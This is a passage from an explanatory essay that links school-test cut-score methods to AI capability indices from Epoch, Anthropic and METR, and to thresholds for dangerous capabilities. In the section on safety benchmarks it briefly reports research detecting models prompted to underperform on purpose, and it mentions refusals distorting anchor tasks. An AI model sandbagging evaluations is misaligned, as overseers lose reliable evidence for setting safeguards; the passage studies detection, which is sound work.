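Question E would be easy to spot, because its difficulty changed by -1.5 while the others changed by about -0.5. The state could drop it, provided the remaining anchors still covered its topic. But if all five questions had leaked, they might all have changed by -1.5, and the results would look like those of an unusually good year group.

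AI benchmarks leak easily because models learn from the internet. In the example, a leak makes the newer test takers look too strong, so a developer would apply safeguards too early. Refusals can cause the opposite error, which is worse. If newer models refuse the anchor tasks more often than older ones did, the anchors look harder, the cut score rises, and a dangerous model may stay below it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

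The best way to build a vertical scale would be to give every test to every student. Reckase considers this impossible because there would be too many questions, many of them far too hard or too easy. AI models don't get tired or discouraged, so researchers can give the same models every test and link the tests through those models' results instead of through shared questions.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Google DeepMind funded the work, and the research organisation Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is close to the one for school tests:

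score = 1 / (1 + exp(-slope × (capability - difficulty)))

A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. How steeply the score rises with capability depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The main difference from item response theory is that each data point is a model's average score on a whole benchmark, not its answer to one question.

To see how the linking works, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 4. Model A scores 50 per cent on the old benchmark, whose difficulty is 1.6, so its capability is also 1.6. It scores 12 per cent on the new benchmark, so the formula gives the new benchmark a difficulty of 2.1. Model B, which has taken only the new benchmark, scores 88 per cent, so its capability is 2.6. The formula predicts that B would score 98 per cent on the old benchmark. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the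 software estimates the slopes, difficulties and capabilities together by finding the values that best fit all the scores.

Ho and colleagues had scores for 1,324 pairs of model and benchmark, about a fifth of all possible pairs. They left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to link the benchmarks on a common scale. To set the scale's zero and unit, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When they repeated the analysis with random selections of benchmarks, the estimate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95 per cent of cases.

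The top of the scale is less reliable. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and scores near zero show that a benchmark is hard but not how hard it is. Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark in two also gives it more weight in the index, even though the questions are the same.

They also looked for signs that developers were training for the tests, by comparing benchmarks on which a major developer had published a score with benchmarks that developers had ignored. Models' capabilities came out 0.12 higher on the first group, which is less than three months of progress and could easily be chance. This is mildly reassuring, although publishing a score is a crude sign that a developer has optimised for a test.

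An index like this could show whether AI progress is speeding up. In simulated data with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months if it affected all models. But they also detected a speed-up in 38 per cent of simulations where the pace didn't change. That error rate is acceptable if a detection only prompts further investigation, but too high if a decision rests on it alone. In the real data, they found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, at least several months before reasoning models became widespread.

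### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on the pace of AI progress, which such an index measures. Anthropic introduced its own version in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Internal benchmarks are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't check them. They also share few models and tests with the public data, so Anthropic warns that its scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

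Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left wide error bars around its score. Anthropic looked for an acceleration by fitting one straight line to its earlier models and another to its later ones, using only models that had advanced its own record. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on the break point. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With a break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but the second line then covered only two models, released two months apart. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was back within the error bars of the old trend.

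Anthropic removed some benchmarks and models to test the result and found it fairly stable, but still considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty. The company used the mix of tests it already tracked internally. This was a sensible safeguard against choosing benchmarks to suit the answer, but nobody designed that mix to be representative.

The index couldn't show why progress had sped up. Anthropic interviewed the researchers behind the gains it could identify and concluded that AI had not helped much. It also surveyed technical staff, who reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because research also depends on computing power. The AI help reflected in the scores came from earlier models, since Mythos Preview had not yet contributed to a successor.

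METR used Anthropic's index again to assess the company's progress to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

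Reckase would recognise this problem, because the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from choices of method rather than from new evidence about the models. It runs from almost no acceleration to nearly triple the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement possibly less than a year away. Such an extrapolation depends heavily on which figure in the range it starts from.

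### METR's time horizon

A capability of 2.65 means little to anyone who hasn't used the models around it. METR measures difficulty in a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a human. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task on which it succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(-slope × (log(time horizon) - log(task length))))

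This is the school formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. In principle METR can add a new task just by timing people on it, without any anchor tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the human times are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because METR's testers know less about the background to each task. It also warns that a time horizon of two hours doesn't mean a model can work alone for two hours. Human time is also only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for AI, since a task may take people all day just because it is tedious.

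In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. Many of the changed or removed tasks were confusing, had scoring errors, or let a model get credit by cheating. METR also moved its tests to different software. The table shows how the estimates changed for five models, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change |
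|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | -35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | -57% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Nearly all the new estimates fall within the old intervals, but the estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up, so the trend became steeper. Time horizons since 2023 doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one, which means they grew 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold per year, respectively. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulties, which is a smaller version of the problem of changing school subjects.

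The revision would have been awkward for a developer whose threshold was based on time horizon. If the threshold had been 200 minutes, GPT-5 would have been below it in December and above it in January, though the model had not changed. This would not have surprised a developer that paid attention to GPT-5's old interval, which ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some were no longer publicly available, and very old ones would have needed major changes to the tools that let them attempt the tasks. Linking through shared test takers is fragile because an outside evaluator can't bring back a model that its developer has withdrawn, whereas a school can reprint an old question. Changing the software also had some effect. On the old tasks, o3's time horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR found that o3 did significantly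 better with the old software.

The revision helped most at the top of the scale. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated how long the rest take, so the difficulties were least certain for the tasks that matter most in measuring the strongest models.

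The improvement didn't last. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even the expanded suite nearly saturated. In March, METR (2026) said its results were becoming more sensitive to the details of the analysis. Fixing one statistical mistake had lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on earlier ones. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, is wide, as expected with a nearly saturated suite.

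### Several abilities instead of one

An index with one number per model assumes that a model better at one thing is better at everything. Ho and colleagues found clear exceptions. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, a test of multimodal ability. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

In 2026, researchers extended the Epoch index to four abilities. Each benchmark has four weights, called loadings, which show how much it depends on each ability. Leaving out an allowance for lucky guesses, the formula is:

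score = 1 / (1 + exp(-(loading 1 × ability 1 + ... + loading 4 × ability 4 - difficulty)))

The researchers called the abilities fluid intelligence (measured by abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and legacy question answering (measured by older benchmarks). They also put groups of people on the scale, from average adults to committees of experts. The best models scored above every human group in scientific knowledge, but still below human experts in fluid intelligence. A single index has to put a model either above or below the experts, so it would be wrong about one of these two abilities.

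Estimating four abilities takes far more data than estimating one. The researchers had scores for only 6 per cent of all pairs of test taker and benchmark, or about six scores per test taker. At first, the analysis gave different ability estimates each time they ran it. To get consistent estimates, they had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new models tend to improve on older ones from the same family. Even then, four of the ten runs put the human groups in quite different places on the scale for long tasks.

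No current leading model had been tested on the eight legacy benchmarks that best define the fourth ability, so those models' positions came from the assumptions instead of test results. AI testing has moved from short questions to long tasks in a few years, a much bigger change than the one from fifth-grade to sixth-grade mathematics.

The formula also adds abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires every ability at once, but they couldn't get it to converge. That version may better match how many dangerous projects work. A model that knows the theory behind a weapon but gives bad laboratory advice may be little help to a novice, and a high total score would hide this.

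A single average can be even more misleading for tests of how safely models behave. Rivera, Shah, Africa and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave 192 models more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They found three dimensions, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Two of the benchmarks ranked models in almost the same order, since both reward refusing harmful requests. A third benchmark rewards answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, and models that did well on it tended to do worse on the first two. An average of these three benchmarks counts refusal twice, and the third score then partly cancels it.

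Two models with the same score can behave quite differently. Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that a 40-question test could not distinguish, but the models in a typical pair gave different results on 1,052 questions.

Rivera and colleagues' method can also catch some models that underperform on purpose. When they prompted models to do badly on certain kinds of question, the pattern of answers identified 90 per cent of them, but also flagged 10 per cent of honest models. Models that did worse on all kinds of question simply looked less able, but comparing them with their own past results caught 84 per cent. Rivera and colleagues expect that models trained to underperform, rather than prompted to, would be harder to catch. Because the pattern of answers can reveal deliberate underperformance, a developer linking two suites has good reason to check individual answers to the anchor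 tasks as well as the average.

### General progress and particular dangers

These scales are good evidence about general progress. Ho and colleagues found that their index accounts for 85 per cent of the variation between models in the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85). This agreement is encouraging because the two scales use different units and methods, although both rely heavily on technical tasks.

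A capability threshold usually concerns a particular skill, which a general index may not track. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the index's average R² was 0.71. If models' scores on such a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, a prediction from the index will typically be off by about 11 points. The error could easily be larger for a dangerous skill, because developers treat these skills differently. A company could train a model intensively on hacking and barely change an index built from hundreds of benchmarks. It could also remove material about weapons from the training data, and the index might keep rising while the dangerous skill stayed the same.

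A benchmark for the dangerous subject doesn't fully solve the problem either. The four-ability index includes a multiple-choice test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons, on which experts in the field scored 43 per cent and the best model 81 per cent. The model has clearly memorised more chemistry than any one expert, but this doesn't show that it could guide someone through making a weapon, which is what Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds describe.

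Epoch AI has built a separate cyberattack index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. Epoch called Mythos Preview a major advance in this skill. The blog post *How good is Mythos?* compares the model with the recent trend on cyber tests and places it roughly on trend, or at most a few weeks ahead, and essentially level with GPT-5.5. Both assessments could be right for the tests they used. But a developer with a threshold between "on trend" and "major advance" would have to decide which tests count before seeing the scores.

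A developer that wants to keep a cyberattack threshold fixed should therefore build its scale from cyberattack tasks, keep some of them secret as anchors, and preserve its old models so that it can run each new suite on them. This scale will have wider error bars than a general index because fewer tests are available to build it. The general index is still useful for deciding when to test, since a jump like the one Anthropic measured for Mythos Preview is a good reason to run the cyberattack tests early.

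## Making cuts agree across grades

A state with a vertical scale can see that its sixth-grade cut is lower than its fifth-grade cut, but someone still has to decide which to move. A state without a common scale can spot the same problem in its impact data, for instance if 66 per cent of fifth-graders are proficient but only 40 per cent of seventh-graders are. Vertical articulation then means deciding how much of the gap comes from differences between the students and how much from differences between the panels that set the cuts, and adjusting the cuts accordingly.

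### Uneven cuts in 26 states

In 2007 the Thomas B. Fordham Institute, an education think tank, and the testing organisation NWEA published the best-known study of the problem. According to Education Week (2007), John Cronin and three colleagues at NWEA estimated how hard it was to reach the proficient level in each grade in 26 states, using schools whose pupils took both the state's test and NWEA's own computerised test, the Measures of Academic Progress. If, for example, 40 per cent of these pupils were proficient on the state test, the equivalent cut on NWEA's test was the score that 40 per cent of them reached. The researchers could then compare cuts across grades and states by finding each score's percentile rank among all students in the same grade in NWEA's comparison group.

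The table gives the results from *The Proficiency Illusion* for California's 2006 reading tests. A cut at the 61st percentile means a student has to do better than 61 per cent of the comparison group.

| Grade | California's proficient cut, percentile | Median cut in 26 states, percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61 | 30.5 |
| 4 | 43 | 29 |
| 5 | 53 | 31 |
| 6 | 56 | 33 |
| 7 | 52 | 32 |
| 8 | 56 | 36 |

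A Californian girl who is exactly average for the comparison group every year would miss proficient in grade 3, reach it in grade 4, and miss it again in grades 5 through 8. Her parents would think she had one good year, although her standing among other children never changed.

The medians are much smoother because the states' jumps tend to cancel out, but they still drift upwards. Education Week reported that eighth-graders tended to find their tests harder to pass than third-graders did, even after the researchers allowed for the children's development and the difficulty of the content. A school system could therefore appear to get worse in higher grades when only the standard had changed.

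These estimates depend on the two tests measuring much the same thing. If California's third-grade test covered skills that NWEA's did not, the third-grade estimate of 61 could be somewhat off. But a gap of 18 percentile points between neighbouring grades is probably too large to be explained by differences in what the tests cover.

The Fordham Institute later described a follow-up by NWEA that still found this unevenness, using data up to 2010 from 35 states in mathematics and 37 in reading. The strictest and most lenient states were 52 percentiles apart in eighth-grade mathematics. Individual states also set much harder standards in some grades than in others.

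Fordham expected to find states lowering their standards to look better under the No Child Left Behind Act, but it found "a walk to the middle" instead, as it recalled in Education Next's *Let's Not Replace the Honesty Gap with a Reality Gap*. Deliberate manipulation is therefore not an obvious explanation for the jumps within states. Ordinary disagreement between panels could produce many of them. Suppose a cut would typically move by 0.2 standard deviations of student ability if a different panel set it. Near the middle of the distribution, that changes the share of proficient students by about 8 percentage points. The difference between two grades with separate panels would then typically vary by 8 × √2, or about 11 points, even if the children and the intended standard were equally good in both grades.

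### Moderated standards and vertical scales

In *Vertical Equating for State Assessments*, Lissitz and Huynh (2003) proposed that states use vertically moderated standards to make cuts agree across grades. They recommended choosing cuts so that each performance level, as defined by its descriptors, has the same general meaning in every grade, and the share of students in each level (the impact data) follows a smooth trend from grade to grade.

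The second condition depends on Lissitz and Huynh's assumption that teachers' efforts and expectations are about the same in every grade, which implies that statewide results should not vary wildly between grades. But if a state does teach seventh-grade mathematics badly, requiring a smooth trend will hide the problem.

The psychologist Gregory Cizek edited a special issue of *Applied Measurement in Education* on moderation in 2005. Computerized Assessments and Learning's *South Carolina Standard Setting Study 2* (2009), a literature review for a state oversight committee, draws on his introduction to describe moderation as a step taken after a state has written its curriculum standards and tests. Moderation is meant to produce a consistent set of performance standards, which should also allow reasonable predictions about how students will do later.

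A vertical scale measures growth from one grade to the next. If a girl scores 300 in third grade and 350 in fourth, she has learned something, but the scores don't show whether she has learned enough for fourth grade. Moderated standards show whether she has kept up with what the state expects, without measuring how much she has learned. *Measuring Growth with the MCAS Tests* (DePascale, 2006) describes a student who is below proficient at the end of fifth grade. A year later he may well be above the fifth-grade standard and still be no closer to the sixth-grade standard than he was to the fifth-grade one.

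DePascale therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat the two methods as alternatives, since a state can use both. The South Carolina review attributes the opposite view to him in its conclusion, but it also recommends that the state try both methods.

The scores that states report can hide a student's progress. Massachusetts reported every grade's test results on a scale from 200 to 280 and set the proficient cut at 240 in each grade. A student who scored 244 two years in a row had still progressed, because the second test was harder and had a higher standard. The matching scores meant only that she was slightly above the proficient cut both times.

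Moderation also links tests much more weakly than a common scale does. Lissitz and Huynh cite a ranking of four ways to relate tests, in which equating needs the strongest assumptions and gives the strongest link, followed by calibration, projection and moderation. Their proposal combines projection and moderation. Because these need weaker assumptions, a state can use the proposal for subjects such as science, where the geology taught in one year may have little in common with the physics taught in another.

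### Smoothing the percentages

Suppose six panels have recommended proficient cuts for grades 3 to 8, and the shares of students at or above them are 62, 48, 66, 51, 40 and 58 per cent. The state wants a smoother sequence. The simplest option is to give every grade the same share, such as the average of 54.2 per cent. Another is to trust the panels for grades 3 and 8 and draw a straight line between their shares. A third is to fit the straight line that minimises the sum of the squared differences between it and all six panels' shares.

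To put any of these into practice, the state has to convert shares back into cuts. If abilities in a grade are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then:

cut = Φ⁻¹(1 - share at or above the cut)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Φ used earlier for classification accuracy, so it gives the point below which a chosen share of students falls. In grade 7, the panel's 40 per cent corresponds to a cut of Φ⁻¹(0.60), or 0.25, and the least-squares line's 51.6 per cent corresponds to a cut of -0.04. The state would therefore lower the seventh-grade cut by 0.29 standard deviations, which is a little over two points on a test where students' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points.

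The table shows the share of students at or above the cut under each method. Brackets show the change in the cut in standard deviations, where a positive change makes the standard stricter.

| Grade | Panels | Equal shares | Line between end grades | Least-squares line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 54.2% (+0.20) | 62.0% (0) | 58.4% (+0.09) |
| 4 | 48% | 54.2% (-0.15) | 61.2% (-0.33) | 56.7% (-0.22) |
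| 5 | 66% | 54.2% (+0.31) | 60.4% (+0.15) | 55.0% (+0.29) |
| 6 | 51% | 54.2% (-0.08) | 59.6% (-0.22) | 53.3% (-0.06) |
| 7 | 40% | 54.2% (-0.36) | 58.8% (-0.48) | 51.6% (-0.29) |
| 8 | 58% | 54.2% (+0.10) | 58.0% (0) | 50.0% (+0.20) |

All three methods make the seventh-grade standard easier and the fifth-grade standard harder, but they differ in how much, and in whether they change the eighth-grade standard at all. Under the least-squares line, 8 per cent of eighth-graders lose their proficient rating because of what panels decided about younger children.

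Setting cuts so that **equal shares** of students reach each level in every grade is easy to explain and removes every jump between grades. However, the first year's results then can't show which grades are doing well. Later changes would still show up, because the cuts stay fixed while students improve or decline. According to the South Carolina review, Lewis and Haug suggested in the 2005 special issue that a state keep two cuts for each grade. One would match the percentile of a base grade and be used to track progress, and the other would express what students should eventually know.

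In 1999, South Carolina agreed on general definitions of its levels for all grades, then set cuts for grades 3 and 8 only and used a simple trend line to work out the cuts for grades 4 to 7. Zieky and Perie estimate that judging two grades instead of six reduces the judges' time from 312 days to 104.

Using only two panels makes the results for every other grade depend on them. If the third-grade panel is lenient and raises its share by 10 points, the fifth-grade share rises by 6, even though nobody has looked at the fifth-grade test. Lissitz and Huynh thought two grades were the minimum and states might need three. A panel for a middle grade would at least give the state a sign that the line may be wrong. In the example, the sixth-grade panel's 51 per cent is well below the 59.6 per cent on the line.

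**Fitting a curve.** Fitting a curve to the shares from all six panels reduces the effect of any one panel. If the panels' errors are independent and the same size, a least-squares line gives a grade 5 or grade 6 share with 43 per cent of a single panel's error, compared with 72 per cent for interpolation between the end grades. However, the state has to pay for all six panels and judge how much to smooth and what shape the trend should take. A curve flexible enough to pass through all six points does no smoothing, while a straight line can't represent a real dip in the middle grades.

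### Cuts that predict the next grade

Lissitz and Huynh also wanted "proficient" to mean that a student had learned enough in one grade to be likely to succeed in the next. They recommended showing judges the next grade's test and curriculum, along with a chart of the topics the two grades' tests share.

"Likely" needs a number. Assume again that abilities are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each grade, and that students' results in neighbouring grades have a correlation of r. If p is the chance of success that a borderline student should have next year, then:

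cut this year = (cut next year + √(1 - r²) × Φ⁻¹(p)) / r

In the example, 58 per cent of eighth-graders are proficient, which puts the eighth-grade cut at -0.20. Suppose r is 0.8. If a borderline seventh-grader should have an even chance of being proficient next year, the seventh-grade cut is -0.25 and 60 per cent of seventh-graders reach it. Requiring a two-in-three chance lowers the share to 47 per cent, and a four-in-five chance lowers it to 35 per cent.

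The chance required at each step matters far more when the calculation is repeated down through the grades. With a two-in-three chance at every step, the shares of students counted as proficient from grade 8 down to grade 3 are 58, 47, 34, 20, 9 and 2 per cent. The third-grade share is so low because each grade adds its own safety margin to the one above. With an even chance at every step, it would be 73 per cent. So a state that wants forward-looking cuts in every grade can't require much more than an even chance each year unless it is willing to fail most of its youngest students.

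Analysts can estimate the chance of success from the records of students who have taken both tests, often using logistic regression, which fits a curve like the one in the Body of Work method. Kannan and Sgammato (2017), in *Articulation of Cut Scores in the Context of the Next-Generation Assessments*, note that such methods have become increasingly popular for predicting and articulating cuts. A new testing programme has no such records, so it has to rely on judges.

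*Vertically Moderated Standards* (Ferrara, Johnson and Chen, 2004) describes how one state worked with the American Institutes for Research to make its cut scores agree across grades. The state wanted second-graders to count as "on track" in reading if they were heading for proficient in third grade. It had already rejected linear interpolation because its advisers doubted that children's reading improves by equal amounts each year.

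A panel of 24 people, mostly teachers, first set the third-grade cut using bookmarks and a criterion of 0.67. Another panel of 24 then set the cuts for kindergarten, first and second grade. After its first round on the second-grade test, the second panel saw the page in its booklet that matched the percentile of the third-grade cut. Five members of the third-grade panel joined the judges to discuss it. The judges then considered whether a student barely on track should be able to answer the questions between that page and their own bookmark.

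The second-grade panel set its final cut at page 45, the page that matched the third-grade cut, and 72 per cent of students reached the standard in both grades. Seventeen of the 19 judges who returned an evaluation form called the matching page very or somewhat important to their decision. But the panel's median was already page 45 before anyone saw the matching page, so the result is weak evidence that showing it to the judges brought the cuts into agreement. The kindergarten judges moved from page 52 to page 54, away from their matching page of 49, so they were evidently willing to ignore the comparison when they disagreed with it.

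Ferrara and colleagues ran a simulation to find out how well the second-grade cut would predict third-grade results, since they would have had to wait a year for real results. They took the abilities of 9,933 real second-graders and calculated third-grade abilities under 12 scenarios. These combined four amounts of growth with three patterns: everyone gains equally, weaker students catch up, or stronger students pull further ahead. The second-grade cut was 1.27 and the third-grade cut was 0.88, each on its own grade's scale.

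| Growth, in logits | Correct predictions if all gain equally | Correct predictions if weaker students catch up |
|---|---|---|
| -0.39 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 89.7% | 87.3% |
| 0.39 | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| 0.78 | 78.7% | 75.7% |

The third pattern gave the same results as equal gains. Every wrong prediction concerned a child who was not on track in second grade but became proficient in third. Ferrara and colleagues link this to the panel's stated wish to avoid missing children who needed help.

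However, the simulation guarantees that result. A child at or above 1.27 can fall below 0.88 only by losing more than 0.39, and no scenario includes a loss that large. The 100 per cent in the first row is also guaranteed, since a loss of 0.39 equals the difference between the cuts. Because the two tests had separate scales, a growth of 0 doesn't mean that a child learned nothing.

Real students' rankings change from year to year. If results in the two grades had a correlation of 0.8 and 72 per cent of students passed each test, about 9 per cent of all students would be on track in second grade and then miss proficient in third. Another 9 per cent would do the reverse. The predictions would be right about 83 per cent of the time, which is within the range of the simulation, but the errors would be quite different from those in the simulation.

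Even real data would be hard to interpret, because schools act on the predictions. The state planned intensive teaching for children who were not on track. If that teaching works, more of them become proficient and the second-grade cut appears less accurate. An alert threshold for AI would have the same problem. Suppose a developer responds to an alert by removing weapons material from its training data, and the next model stays below the capability threshold. Nobody could easily tell whether the alert was false or the response worked.

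### One panel for the whole set

Formulas don't account for what the tests contain, so many states have a cross-grade panel make the final adjustment. A guide from the National Center for the Improvement of Educational Assessment, NCIEA (2021), recommends a panel of 6 to 10 people. It might include five state and district policy experts and three judges from the original panels who can explain how their groups chose the first cuts.

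North Carolina tried to prevent most inconsistencies before it reached that stage. *Observation and Report on North Carolina End-of Grade (3-8), End-of-Course* (Cizek, 2019) describes a four-day workshop on the state's mathematics tests. On the first day, teachers drafted level descriptors and compared them with those for neighbouring grades. The 58 teachers working on the general tests then split into three groups, each setting cuts for a band of grades. Because the same people applied much the same idea of a borderline student to several tests, a strict group would be strict across all the grades in its band.

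On the last afternoon, most of the teachers went home and the table leaders stayed to review the cuts for all grades together. They saw bar charts showing the share of students at each level in every grade, along with results from earlier years. For the general tests, the facilitator began by proposing changes of one or two raw score points in three grades. The table leaders discussed whether students would cope with the next grade and how demanding each test was. To save time, the facilitator then summed up their views and put a full set of adjusted cuts on the screen.

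Cizek, who also advised the state's education department, judged the workshop sound overall. The changes were small compared with the seventh-grade change in the worked example, which would be two to four points. Still, after days of question-by-question judgement, the process ended with a facilitator suggesting numbers to a small group late in the afternoon. In the parallel session for students with significant disabilities, the table leaders proposed the changes themselves. That took longer, partly because staff had to type each change into a spreadsheet and draw a new chart.

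In 2014, Smarter Balanced used the bookmark method to set cuts for grades 3 to 8 and 11. The eleventh-grade cuts were meant to show readiness for college, and the cuts for younger students to show that they were on track for it. During the vertical articulation that followed, Smarter Balanced made cuts harder to change by requiring a two-thirds majority. This rule favors the original panels' cuts, which is reasonable if the cross-grade panel has spent much less time with each test.

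### Filling in grades 9 and 10

Some states then wanted to use the high school tests in grades 9 and 10, for which Smarter Balanced had no cuts. In 2015, AIR interpolated cuts for these grades from the cuts for grades 8 and 11. Smarter Balanced (2017) describes how 11 language arts teachers and 10 mathematics teachers met to check the results.

The teachers had little room to change the cuts for grades 9 and 10. The cuts for grades 8 and 11 were fixed, and those in between had to rise or stay level from one grade to the next. In language arts, the lowest cut was 2487 in grade 8 and 2493 in grade 11, so the lowest cuts for grades 9 and 10 had to fall within that six-point range. The teachers also had no level descriptors for those two grades and had to work from the grade 11 ones.

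The language arts group raised three cuts by one or two points, and all 11 members rated all six final cuts reasonable. The mathematics group raised three cuts by two to four points and was much less happy. According to the report's summary, only 12 per cent agreed that the final cuts were reasonable, but that is a percentage of ratings rather than of teachers. Ten teachers each rated six cuts, and of the 60 ratings, 7 were favourable, 16 were unfavourable and 37 were "uncertain".

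Most of the mathematics teachers were therefore unwilling to endorse the cuts, though they were not convinced that the cuts were wrong. They accepted interpolation as a way to find a number between two others, but they had come to check the numbers against what students should know, and nobody had written that down for ninth grade. Some schools teach algebra and geometry as separate courses and others mix them, so the teachers could not assume that a ninth-grader had covered any particular topic. One wrote that the cuts seemed related "just to interpolation of data".

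Their votes also show how unstable such judgements can be. One afternoon, a motion to raise the lowest ninth-grade cut from 2515 to 2517 failed, with two votes in favour, six against and two abstentions. An hour later, after the group had raised the corresponding tenth-grade cut, the same motion passed by seven votes to three. The next morning, six of the ten wanted to raise the top ninth-grade cut from 2676 to 2682, short of the two-thirds needed.

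Smarter Balanced's final cuts for Level 3, its benchmark level, rise steadily in both subjects, but the share of students who reach them does not follow a steady trend.

| Grade | Mathematics cut | Students at or above | Language arts cut | Students at or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2586 | 32% | 2567 | 41% |
| 9 | 2601 | 27% | 2571 | 38% |
| 10 | 2614 | 33% | 2577 | 47% |
| 11 | 2628 | 33% | 2583 | 41% |

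The students tested in each grade may not have been comparable, or the scale may not capture how much students learn in high school. Either way, placing the cuts on a smooth line on a vertical scale did not produce the smooth shares that Lissitz and Huynh recommend. A state has to choose whether to smooth the cuts or the shares. Smarter Balanced concluded that the interpolated cuts looked reasonable and that participants had no serious objections to them, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematics teachers' ratings.

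### Does smoothing override the judges?

The mathematics teachers' complaint applies to every kind of smoothing. A panel spends days reading questions and descriptors to decide what a proficient seventh-grader can do. If the state then lowers the cut to make the chart look better, the number no longer represents that decision. The descriptor stays the same, but some students who now count as proficient can't do what it describes. The South Carolina review warns that changing a cut to reach an appealing result "forfeits and corrupts the determination and evaluation of growth".

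Defenders of smoothing can reply that a single panel's number is the noisiest part of the process. Another panel would have chosen a different number, so the results for neighbouring grades are evidence about which way this one erred. If five panels produce shares between 48 and 66 per cent and one produces 40, that one was probably on the strict side.

Both sides have a point, and how far to smooth depends on how noisy the panels are. Imagine that each panel's cut differs from the trend for two reasons, random error in the panel and a real difference in what the grade demands. The best estimate then moves each cut part of the way to the trend:

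share of the gap to close = (panel error)² / ((panel error)² + (real variation)²)

In the worked example, the six cuts scatter around the least-squares line by about 0.26 standard deviations. The share of the gap that the state should close is the square of the panels' typical error divided by the square of that figure. If panels typically err by 0.10, the share is about 15 per cent, and the seventh-grade cut would fall by 0.04 instead of 0.29. If they typically err by 0.25, the share is more than 90 per cent, and the cut would fall by about 0.27. Moving every cut all the way to the line makes sense only if the grades have no real differences.

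States rarely know the panel error. The spread of opinion within a panel usually understates it, because the judges have had the same training and persuaded one another. To measure it properly, a state would need separate panels for the same test. The South Carolina review recommends something similar, advising the state to build a vertical scale, set moderated cuts by two independent methods, and then work out why the results differ instead of averaging them. Doing this for every grade would be expensive, but a state could do it for one or two grades and use the result to decide how much to smooth the cuts for the rest.

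The published evidence doesn't settle how well moderated cuts work. Routledge's description of the 2005 special issue lists the AIR work and two South Carolina cases, one in science and one in English and mathematics. Going by its abstract in REL Southeast's list, the science article describes the judges' meetings, the technical advisers' deliberations and the state's final decisions. Such accounts can help anyone planning the same exercise, but they don't test whether the cuts were right. According to the South Carolina review, Cizek acknowledged in 2005 that explicit empirical evidence for using the method with tests of this kind was missing.

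The same review cites an analysis of South Carolina's older tests, in which proficient students were more likely to stay proficient than other students were to become proficient. Almost any cut would produce this result, because strong students tend to remain strong. Lissitz and Huynh recommended a more demanding check, in which states would review every year whether their levels still worked and whether any needed to change.

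Kannan (2016), in *Vertical Articulation of Cut Scores Across the Grades*, reviewed the available methods and surveyed several state education departments about which ones they used. She found that all the methods had limitations and advised states to combine them. Combining methods is sensible, provided the state decides beforehand what to do when they give different results, because otherwise it can choose whichever result it prefers.

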